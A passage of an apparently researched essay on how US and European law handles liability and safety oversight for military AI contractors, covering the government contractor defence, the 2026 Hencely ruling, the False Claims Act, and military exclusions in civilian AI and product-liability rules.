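The government contractor defence removed much of that exposure. David Boyle was the copilot of a Marine helicopter that crashed off Virginia during a training exercise in 1983. He survived the impact but drowned. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, recounts that the escape hatch opened outward, following the military's design specifications. Water pressure holds such a hatch shut. His father could not sue the government or the officials who had approved the design, so he sued the manufacturer, United Technologies, and a jury awarded $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award.

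In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court created a defence for contractors by a vote of 5–4, although no statute provided one. Justice Scalia's majority opinion started from an exception in the Tort Claims Act that keeps the government immune when its officials exercise discretion. Choosing a military design is such an exercise, because officials have to balance safety against combat performance. If juries could penalise the manufacturer for following the design, they would in effect be overruling those officials, and the firm would pass the cost back to the government in its prices. A state-law claim over a design defect therefore fails if:

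1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court added the third condition because a contractor might otherwise gain by keeping quiet. It then sent the case back, since it was unclear whether a reasonable jury could have found for Boyle's father under the new test.

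The defence generally does not cover a stock model that the government buys, or a feature that the specifications did not address. Scalia gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The maker can supply that capacity and also include a safety feature that state law requires, so the defence would not protect it if it left the feature out.

Justice Brennan, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought that only Congress should grant such a defence. He also warned that approval might amount to "no more than a rubber stamp from a federal procurement officer" who lacked the expertise to find the defect. Lower courts took this worry seriously. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that officials had to have exercised some judgement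 over the design, and that a government signature on the contractor's drawings was not enough.

### The separate shield for combat

On 3 July 1988, a week after the *Boyle* decision, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14. Relatives sued the government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system for design defects, according to the opinion in *Koohi v. United States* (reproduced by Justia). Judge Tashima's opinion in *Nejad v. United States* describes a related suit in which the families of four passengers sued 12 contractors as well as the government.

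The federal appeals court in California rejected the claims in *Koohi* in 1992. The Tort Claims Act keeps the government immune from claims arising out of "combatant activities" in wartime. The court reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that a suit against the weapon's makers would create such a duty indirectly. The ruling protected contractors more broadly than *Boyle*, because the makers did not have to show that anyone had approved the disputed feature or that they had warned of its dangers.

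*Saleh v. Titan* (2009) extended the idea to services. Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators there. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that nobody could bring such a claim against a contractor that was integrated into combat activities under military command. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the judges had departed from *Boyle* and overridden a decision by Congress not to give contractors the government's immunity. The Court declined in 2011.

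The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject 15 years later in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan on Veterans Day 2016, which killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which ran services on the base. The military knew that he had been involved with the Taliban but cleared him for work under a policy of hiring Afghans.

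Fluor's contract required it to supervise its workers, and base rules required escorts for workers like Nayeb outside their work sites. The Army's investigation found that Fluor let Nayeb check out tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb inside the base. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when the bomb went off. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts applied the rule from *Saleh* and held that he could not sue, even if Fluor had disobeyed the military.

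On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed this decision 6–3. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson, wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. Nobody had ordered Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so the company could have obeyed both the Army and state law. The majority assumed without deciding that the government's interest in combat can displace state law, but said the conduct must still be fairly attributable to the military. The ruling lets Hencely's suit continue but does not establish that Fluor is liable.

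Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the federal government sole power over war and leaves no room for state negligence law. He expected Fluor to blame the military for clearing Nayeb, which would lead to demands for sensitive documents and questioning of commanders. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might also owe all the compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because a court cannot make the government pay its share. That would put Fluor in much the same position as Stencel.

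The government, which is the buyer, had sided with the contractor and asked the Court to give contractors broad protection from liability. But the majority quoted a 2008 Pentagon warning that contractors should not expect to escape responsibility for their own actions by claiming the government's immunity.

Early commentary has focused on contractors' increased exposure to liability. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that firms were poised to reconsider risk and contract pricing. The VFW (2026), a veterans' organisation, welcomed the decision. Miller Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026) judged that it weakened key defences, although law firms that advise contractors have some incentive to emphasise the risks. More usefully, Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption*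 (2026) described a shift from a categorical rule to an inquiry into the contractor's particular conduct. Contractors may still win many of these cases, but they will more often have to hand over documents and go through a trial first.

Congress could reverse the decision. In an August 2026 briefing, the Congressional Research Service sets out options ranging from restoring the shield by statute to removing what is left of it. It also notes that the ruling overrides the tests used by the appeals courts for Washington, D.C., and for the region that includes Pennsylvania.

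The ruling matters most directly to AI firms that keep engineers in the field. If a contractor's employee installed an update on a drone after the unit had told the firm not to, *Hencely* would help an injured soldier sue. Its effect on *Koohi* is less clear. The military plainly chose to fire at the airliner, but the manufacturer alone might have chosen a confusing display, and after *Hencely* a court would have more reason to ask who chose it.

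### Applying *Boyle* to a model that learns

No court appears to have decided how *Boyle* applies to a machine-learned system, so the following example is analysis. Suppose a contractor trains a model to find missile launchers in drone video, and the contract requires 95 per cent accuracy on an agreed test set. On a snowy day during an exercise, the model identifies a friendly truck as a launcher. A soldier loses a leg in the resulting strike and sues the contractor.

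**Did the government approve reasonably precise specifications?** An accuracy score looks a lot like the cooling capacity in Scalia's air conditioner example, because it sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. Nobody in government decided that the model should confuse snow-covered trucks with launchers. If the firm alone chose the training images, the soldier has a good argument that the specifications did not cover the defect.

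The firm could reply that the government approved the finished model. The model file is in one sense the most precise specification possible, since it fixes every number in the network. But an official who approves several billion numbers cannot tell from them how the model will treat a snowy truck. Such approval is an extreme case of the rubber stamp Brennan described, and under *Trevino* a signature alone should not be enough.

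The firm's position improves if officials made real choices, such as supplying the images or setting the model's alarm threshold low because they thought missing a launcher was worse than raising a false alarm. A lawsuit over the threshold would then resemble the one over the hatch, since it would challenge a deliberate military trade-off. Months of government testing might also count as approval of faults that the tests revealed, but it is harder to see how testing could count as approval of a fault that nobody saw.

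How the Pentagon buys software can also affect a contractor's liability. If it uses the exemption for commercial items, as it did for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a plaintiff could argue that the product is closer to a stock helicopter than to one the military designed. The commercial label might therefore help a firm during procurement but weaken its legal defence if it is sued.

If the model scored 96 per cent on the test set, the firm would say that it conformed to the contract and that the truck was one of the errors the contract allowed. On this reading, the contract allows almost any individual mistake as long as the average is good. If the contract also included the term "must not classify friendly vehicles as targets in snow", the same mistake would be a breach, and the defence would fail.

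The usual distinction between design and manufacturing defects is hard to apply to trained models. A badly welded bolt in one aircraft is a manufacturing defect, because that aircraft differs from the approved design. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* lists whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects among the questions lower courts have had to work out. Every copy of a trained model has the same faults, which makes them look like design defects. But if the contract required two people to check each training label and the firm used one, the faulty model is arguably more like the bad weld. Retraining causes another problem, because approval of one version reveals little about a later one.

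**Did the firm warn of the dangers it knew?** The Court's wording of this third condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, not those it should have known about. Suppose an engineer suspects that snow causes problems for a system. A trial would cost $1 million, with a 30 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that costs $10 million to fix. On a fixed-price contract, the firm would expect to lose $4 million by running the trial. It can keep the defence if it finds the flaw and reports it, but it can also keep the defence if it never runs the trial, because it then has no knowledge to report. The condition therefore discourages firms from hiding test results but gives them no reason to run the tests.

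Firms do have some reasons to test. The Pentagon's own trials may expose a flaw later, when it costs more to repair. If the first condition isn't met, the firm would also be liable for dangers it never found, so a careful lawyer might recommend looking for them. Still, a firm would have a much clearer reason to test if it had a duty to warn of dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed.

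A firm's knowledge is also less definite for learned software. The firm knows that the model makes mistakes, but it may not know which ones. A general warning that "the system may misidentify objects" is of almost no use to an official deciding whether to fly in snow. If courts accepted such a warning, the third condition would be very easy to satisfy.

Even without *Boyle*, the soldier might not be able to rely on strict liability for defects. It applies to products, and American courts have not settled when software is one, although new European Union product liability rules expressly include it. He could still sue for negligence, but he would have to show that the firm was careless.

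### Indemnities, the SAFETY Act and secrets

A contractor that loses in court may still avoid the cost if the government has promised to reimburse it. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, asked the government to reimburse what they had paid towards a settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court found no implied promise to do so, which is why firms want an explicit one.

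Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the Pentagon agree to cover a contractor's losses beyond its insurance, including claims by injured third parties, for risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The law dates from the early missile programmes, when a single explosion could have bankrupted a supplier. Senior Pentagon officials would decide whether an AI targeting system is unusually hazardous, and they might be embarrassed to say that it is if they had just called it safe.

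Ordinary cost-reimbursement contracts can contain a milder version of this protection. Under a standard clause, the government repays certain uninsured liabilities to third parties, even when the contractor was negligent, if funds are available. This weakens the case for cost reimbursement in the earlier drone example. If the government also covered four-fifths of the firm's remaining losses from an accident, the firm would spend $3.5 million on safety instead of $11.5 million.

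The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the Act, the seller's liability after an act of terrorism is capped at a set amount of insurance. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies, and a plaintiff can rebut that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. For certification, the seller must submit safety and hazard analyses, and the department must review the design and find it safe for its intended use.

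Few battlefield weapons would benefit from the Act, which mainly concerns terrorism that causes harm in the United States. A surveillance tower on the border is a more plausible candidate. Still, a firm has to do safety work to get the Act's protection, whereas under *Boyle* it can qualify without any hazard analysis, provided officials approved the design. How useful this requirement is depends on how well the department reviews the evidence.

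The state-secrets privilege can end a case before a court considers these questions. The government may withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a court may dismiss the suit if it cannot proceed without that evidence. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), the family of a sailor killed when Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* sued over alleged defects in the Phalanx, an automated gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The appeals court upheld dismissal without deciding whether the gun was defective, because the family could not prove its claim without secret information about the system.

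Courts have not always been able to check whether the secrecy was necessary. The Supreme Court set out the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians who died in a B-29 crash asked for the accident report. The government refused, citing secret equipment on board. The report became public decades later, and it described maintenance failures and little, if anything, about the equipment. The privilege remains "the option of last resort", a phrase Alito quoted in *Hencely*, and the government had not ruled out using it in that case. Plaintiffs suing over a targeting model would need its training data, test results and error rates, which the Pentagon has obvious reasons to keep from an enemy.

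### When a firm lies about its tests

The False Claims Act gives contractors a stronger reason to be honest, because they can be liable under it even if no accident occurs. A firm that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim under the 2025 adjustment. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

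The government can pursue a contractor over falsified tests without waiting for equipment to fail, as it did with Bradken, whose foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast steel parts for Navy submarine hulls. Bradken's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, spent decades falsifying the results of strength and toughness tests so that metal that had failed appeared to have passed. She told investigators that she thought it "stupid" of the Navy to require some tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague noticed altered records in 2017. Bradken agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million, and Thomas was sentenced to 30 months in prison in 2022.

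An AI firm could do something similar by testing a model on its training images and reporting the score as though the images were new. A procurement office might never notice, but an engineer at the firm would know, and the reward gives that engineer a reason to report it. The Act's definition of "knowingly" also includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A firm that certifies that its model performs well in snow after deciding not to look at the snow results therefore faces a greater risk of liability under the Act than under *Boyle*'s third condition.

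However, the Act punishes false claims for payment rather than poor safety. A firm that never tested its system in snow, and never said or implied that it had, owes nothing under the Act. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation did not matter. Officials who hurry to accept a system with known failings may therefore weaken the government's case later. Any money recovered goes to the Treasury and the whistleblower, so an injured soldier gets nothing.

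Secrecy can defeat these suits as well. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked for the contractor TRW, alleged in the 1990s that the company had misrepresented how well its missile-defence software could distinguish warheads from decoys. TRW denied it, and a federal court dismissed her case in 2003 after the government invoked the state-secrets privilege, so no jury decided whether she was right. Her case is the closest of these disputes to one over a military classifier.

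### Why foreign civilians rarely recover

A civilian injured abroad by a US weapon faces nearly all of these barriers, and some that soldiers do not. The Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country as well as those that arise from combat, so the victim cannot successfully sue the government. To sue the manufacturer, the victim needs an American lawyer and a way to find out which company's software helped select the target. If a commander ordered the strike, the firm can argue that the claim challenges the military's own decision, and contractors are still protected from that kind of claim after *Hencely*.

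Courts may also have to apply foreign law. Many states apply the law of the place where the injury happened, and in *Hencely* Alito thought this could mean Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Afghanistan's civil code has 2,416 articles but covers causation in a single sentence. People injured abroad may also be unable to sue in their own country's courts. After the 2003 invasion, for example, the occupation authority in Iraq exempted contractors from Iraqi legal process for work under their contracts.

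The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators at Abu Ghraib, to pay three Iraqis a total of $42 million over claims of torture and other cruel treatment. The case had begun 16 years earlier, and CACI appealed. Careless design is not by itself the kind of violation the statute covers, even though a model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may kill more people.

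More often, the government pays any compensation, by agreement and without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, or about $250,000 per victim, to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655, and the companies that built Aegis paid none of it.

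## Which laws and inspectors cover in-house development

Courts deal with accidents after they happen, but a regulator can act earlier by inspecting a product or requiring tests before it goes on sale. For military AI, the earliest opportunity is during in-house development, which is work that a firm does at its own expense before any military contract governs it, or that government staff do themselves. Civilian AI laws mostly don't cover this work if the product is meant only for armed forces. Some general laws do, but their inspectors look for other problems, such as unguarded machinery and unlicensed exports.

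### Military exclusions in civilian AI laws

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. Article 2 exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a company or a ministry.

This wording settled whether the act covers military AI that a private firm builds without a prior government order. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law organisation, had pointed out that a compromise draft left this unclear. In the final text, the exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a firm that builds a targeting system without an order and offers it only to defence ministries is exempt.

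The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, covers systems that are sold for both military and civilian use or move from one to the other. A firm that sells a system for both purposes has to comply with the act. If a police force takes over a military system, the act applies to the new use, and the police force has to ensure that the system complies. The last sentence of the passage, also available in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, places an army's use of a civilian system outside the act.

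Suppose a European firm sold software like Anduril's Lattice to an army and to a border police force. The act lists detecting people at borders as a high-risk use, so the firm would have to test and document the software for the police, and the army would probably benefit from that work. If the firm dropped the police contract, the act would no longer require this work. The firm could also sell the army a separate version that hadn't gone through the civilian testing. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which the act exempts, is difficult in practice to distinguish from public security, which it covers.

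The exemption may also have a gap. It refers only to AI "systems", while the act's exclusions for research refer to "AI systems or AI models", and the act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company selling such a model only to armed forces still owes those duties. That argument would be hard to win, because the same article preserves member states' powers over national security.

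The preamble justifies the exclusion partly by arguing that public international law is a more appropriate framework for defence. That is reasonable for judging whether a strike is lawful. But the law of war does not require a manufacturer to report near misses or show an auditor its test results, so it does not replace the duties that the exclusion removes.

Deleting the exclusion would not be enough to bring a targeting model under the act's strictest duties. Those duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Weapons are not on the list, and EU machinery law exempts weapons and machines built for military purposes. Legislators would also have to add targeting models to the list.

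The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

### American state laws and the federal memorandum

The United States has no general federal statute on AI safety. The nearest equivalents are state laws on "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose ones. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exemption by amendment.

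California's exclusion is narrower than the EU's because it exempts a kind of risk rather than a kind of product. A company that trained a frontier model solely for the Pentagon would still have to assess the risk of losing control of the model in its own laboratory, since that would not be federal activity. But the act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer. A contract that forbade the company to reveal the model's existence would presumably override the duty to publish. No such conflict exists before the company signs the contract, so the act may constrain in-house development more than what follows.

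The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, but the sections that set out its duties contain no clause about federal contracts. The act covers only nongovernmental developers, so it would not apply to a model the Pentagon trained itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird describes it as closely tracking California's law, and another firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that all three acts share the federal exclusion.

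These exclusions hardly matter for most military AI, because the laws would not apply to it anyway. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that figure, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Anduril and Palantir both earn more than the $500 million a year that makes a frontier developer "large", but a classifier that finds vehicles in drone footage needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model. A contractor that adapts another company's frontier model is probably not covered either, because the definitions concern whoever used that much computing power for training.

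The harm also has to be far greater than a drone would cause by flying into a house. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model does one of a few specified things, such as evading its user's control.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the federal government's own use of AI. It directs agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which federal law defines to include weapons, intelligence and the command of forces but not routine administration such as payroll. It would therefore cover a Pentagon tool that ranked civilian job applicants but not a model that ranked targets. The memorandum also exempts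 the Pentagon from the annual inventory of AI uses that other agencies have to publish. Because it applies only to agencies, it does not cover work in a contractor's laboratory.

### The duties compared

The table shows which of these duties apply to a civilian model, a model sold to both markets, and a military-only model. "Frontier" means the duty comes from state law and applies only above the computing threshold.

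| Duty | Civilian model | Sold to both markets | Military-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | EU: yes, for high-risk uses. US states: frontier developers must follow their own published plan | Same, because of the civilian sales | EU: no. US states: frontier only, and not for risks from lawful federal activity |
| Incident reporting | EU: yes, for high-risk uses. Frontier: within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois | Same, except for harm from the military's lawful use | EU: no. US states: frontier only, with the same exception |
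| Outside audit | EU: for some high-risk uses. Illinois: frontier, every year from 2028 | Same | EU: no. Illinois: frontier only, and the firm may restrict what auditors copy or take away |
| Publication | EU: a public database entry for most high-risk uses. US states: frontier only | Same, with national security redactions | EU: no. US states: frontier only, with national security redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | EU: yes. California and Illinois: safety staff at frontier developers | Same, plus federal protection once the firm has a Pentagon contract | Safety staff at frontier developers in those states; federal protection once the firm has a Pentagon contract |

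Almost nothing in the last column applies to an ordinary military image classifier. The exception is a federal statute that forbids Pentagon contractors from punishing employees for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute protects employees of contractors and subcontractors, so an engineer at a start-up that has never had a government contract could not rely on it.

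The civilian rules are also weaker than they look. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation and Illinois at $3 million for a repeat offence, and in both states only the attorney general can bring a case. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed the act and its own plan, not whether the model is safe. A military-only product is therefore not covered by a public-safety standard for AI that is only partly in place. The gap in oversight looks much larger when military AI is compared with cars.

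### The new European product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even without proof of carelessness. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions and free, open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but it has no exclusion for military products. A contractor's sale of a drone to a defence ministry looks like an ordinary commercial supply, so if the drone fell on a German soldier or someone who lived beside the base, that person should be able to claim from the maker.

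The maker would also have less protection than *Boyle* gives it in the United States. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A court might well decide that a ministry's specification, which is a term of a contract, does not count as a legal requirement.

Several rules especially help people injured by machine-learning software. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. The court considers the product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging its safety. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. A claimant who cannot explain why a neural network mistook a truck for a launcher therefore has some chance of winning, at least if secrecy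 rules do not keep the evidence out of court.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, so an air force cannot use it to recover the price of a wrecked aircraft. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so exploding does not in itself make a missile defective. If a civilian injured in a war outside Europe sued, a court would first have to decide which country's law applied.

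The directive also does little about in-house development. A maker has a defence if it never put the product on the market, so someone injured by a prototype would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. A ministry that writes software for its own use is probably outside the directive too, because it is not engaged in commercial activity. A firm still has a reason to take care during development, because it will have to pay for any faults it leaves in once the product is sold.

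### Inspectors who can visit anyway

General laws apply to a weapons laboratory much as they do to other workplaces. They would apply, for example, to a Texas start-up that is building an armed drone with its investors' money and has no government contract.

**Workplace safety.** The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect the building. Private employers must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Inspectors check for hazards such as unguarded machines, badly stored batteries and chemicals, and propellers that people can walk into. If the drone's software steers it into a technician, OSHA can investigate and fine the firm up to $16,550 for a serious violation or $165,514 for a wilful one, at 2025 rates. But the natural remedy is a fence, which would protect the technician without fixing the software.

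A government laboratory doing the same work gets less outside attention. A 1980 executive order extends workplace protections to federal civilian staff, but it leaves out military personnel and "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". The armed services run their own safety programmes for these.

British law goes further. Employers must protect not only their own staff but also other people whom their work puts at risk. In 2011 Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, a Red Arrows pilot, died when his ejection seat fired on the ground and the parachute failed to open because a bolt was too tight. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the seat's maker, Martin-Baker, for failing to warn the Royal Air Force about this danger. The company pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a court fined it £1.1 million. The prosecution did not depend on a lawsuit by the family or a term in the contract.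 This is about as close as a civilian regulator has come to enforcing product safety against a weapons supplier. However, the regulator acted after a death, and a fault in a neural network would be much harder to explain to a court than an overtightened bolt.

**Airspace.** A drone that the start-up owns and flies for its own purposes is a civil aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates its flights. A drone under 55 pounds normally needs a certified remote pilot who keeps it in sight and below 400 feet. A heavier one needs special permission, such as an experimental certificate, and the FAA will ask where it will fly and what happens if it loses its radio link. Arming a drone requires separate authorisation. The operator of a small drone must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property. This reporting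 duty is stricter than any that AI law imposes on the software.

The FAA is concerned with collisions and crashes and does not examine whether the drone can tell a bus from a missile launcher. Its authority over the drone's design also largely ends when the armed forces take over the drone, because they certify their own aircraft.

US export-control law generally requires a company that makes defence articles to register with the State Department, even if it never exports anything. The company also needs a licence before it shows controlled technical data to a foreign engineer, even one who works in the same building. Officials check who is learning how the weapon works and where it might end up. These checks don't make the weapon safer, and they can hinder safety research. Many of the best researchers on how neural networks fail are not American, and a firm would need permission before one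 of them could examine its targeting model.

Other agencies cover even narrower areas, such as explosives storage and radio transmissions. Even if all of these inspectors visited the start-up, none of them would have any reason to ask how its classifier performs in snow.

### Research that a company funds itself

The government often pays part of what a large contractor spends on development at its "own expense." The Pentagon calls this work independent research and development if the contractor chooses it and no contract requires it. Procurement rules let the firm treat the cost as overhead, like rent, and spread it across its contracts. The government then pays the share assigned to a cost-reimbursement contract, while the firm has to recover a fixed-price contract's share through the price.

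Suppose a prime contractor spends $20 million on drone software that nobody has ordered, and 70 per cent of its overhead is charged to cost-reimbursement contracts. The government repays $14 million. In the earlier drone example, this would cut the firm's share of safety spending, *c*, from 1 to 0.3. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm from an accident, then under the formula it spends $6 million on safety and the accident risk is 3 per cent. A firm that gets nothing back spends nothing on safety, and the risk is 10 per cent. The true *c* is somewhat higher, because heavy overheads make a firm's bids for new work look expensive.

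A start-up that is funded by venture capital and sells finished products at fixed prices has no such arrangement. The older prime contractors therefore have more reason than the newcomers to pay for careful testing before they have a contract.

Auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency check whether the project was independent or already required by a contract, whether employees charged their hours to the right account, and whether each contract bears a fair share of the cost. Larger contractors also have to show that the research is of potential interest to the Pentagon and report it to a government database. These are checks on cost, so if a firm bills $2 million for bad-weather trials, an auditor can confirm that the trials took place and cost that much. The reimbursement would be the same even if the drone crashed in every trial and the engineers changed nothing.

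The government could attach safety conditions to the money, for example by reimbursing a prototype's development only if the firm kept its test failures on file for a later buyer. But the arrangement exists to let firms pursue ideas that no official has thought of, and every condition makes that a little harder. A record-keeping rule seems a small enough burden to be worth it, but a full safety review of every early experiment would be too much.

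The first military official to consider the drone's safety may well work at a test range. If the firm wants to fly there, range staff check that the drone will stay inside the boundary and that someone can bring it down if it does not. This check protects people outside the range but shows little about how the drone would behave in a town. A firm with its own test site can put off any military safety check until it signs a contract, when military safety standards can start to apply. Directive 3000.09 does not require an earlier check, because it binds the Pentagon's own organisations and not a company's private project.

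### Software that government staff write

A tool like RAPID, the airmen's reporting software, generally needs approval from an authorising official before it can run on a military network. This official is a senior person who accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. The approval process grew out of cybersecurity, so the evidence is usually about whether an attacker could get in.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) adds to that evidence. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. It covers software that the department builds or buys, whatever the cost. Any software that runs on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how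 it was built and how secure it is. Tests must also address software safety, "especially for operational technology and mission-critical systems". The instruction does not specify how safe the software must be.

Much of the section on AI concerns developers who use AI to write code. The Pentagon plans to do a lot of this. In February 2026 it asked companies for coding tools that it could provide across the whole department, according to MeriTalk. Under the instruction, developers remain "fully accountable" for AI-generated code and must:

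- treat it as unverified input, with the same or similar review and security testing as code that a person wrote;
- look for safety problems, logical errors and "subtle bugs" before adding it to a system;
- get a human to approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security;
- use only approved AI tools, whose suppliers guarantee that they will not share the government's data or train outside models on it; and
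- record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

A separate paragraph, which matters more for safety, covers software that contains AI. For each "AI-enabled capability", the military organisation responsible must assess the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. This is the closest that any general rule for government-built AI comes to requiring testing before release, and it also covers products the department buys.

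However, the organisation that wants the tool also sets the benchmark and decides whether the tool has met it. The instruction requires periodic independent government tests of cybersecurity, but not of whether a model gives correct answers. A small tool from one air base is also unlikely to be among the programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees. A unit could comply by setting a benchmark of 90 per cent on a convenient set of examples and scoring 92.

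Human review also depends on what the reviewer knows. Code.mil, a Pentagon site for software developers, warns that generative AI introduces new kinds of error and turns engineers from creators into reviewers. Some of the people building tools are not engineers. *Purpose and Scope*, a procedure that a Marine staff sergeant posted on a personal website, is intended to let subject-matter experts build tools with AI "without requiring a background in software engineering". A logistics sergeant will notice an absurd fuel total, but both the sergeant and the AI could miss one that is 8 per cent too low because the code rounds down at every stop. That error could leave a convoy short of fuel.

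This mistake may not trigger the rule on human approval, because the rule applies only to functions critical to safety or security, and a reporting tool does not seem to perform one. The instruction leaves each organisation to classify functions through a "risk-based review", so the outcome depends largely on whether reviewers think of a case like the convoy.

The instruction also favours speed. It tells developers to test continuously rather than treat testing as a final gate, and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. This makes sense for software that changes every week, since a single large test soon goes out of date. Authorising officials are also supposed to accept standard evidence from other parts of the department instead of repeating assessments. That works for a security scan, which should produce the same result at any base, but not for a model's accuracy, which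 depends on local conditions. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) raise a related doubt about whether existing procurement routes can keep pace with purchased systems that depend on changing data and models. The instruction's preferred process, the software acquisition pathway, is one of those routes.

The instruction does not apply to software funded under four research categories, from basic research to prototypes, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Organisations can also request exceptions through an online portal, but the instruction gives no criteria for granting them. Suppliers must report serious security vulnerabilities, but the instruction does not require them to report when a tool gives a dangerous answer.

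Harper reads the line on accountability as suggesting that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. They might face discipline or a poor appraisal, but a lawsuit is unlikely. A 1988 statute generally protects federal employees from personal liability for negligence at work, and *Feres* prevents injured soldiers from suing the government instead. A soldier injured by software that another soldier wrote therefore usually has nobody to sue.

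## Safety engineering and testing that military contracts require

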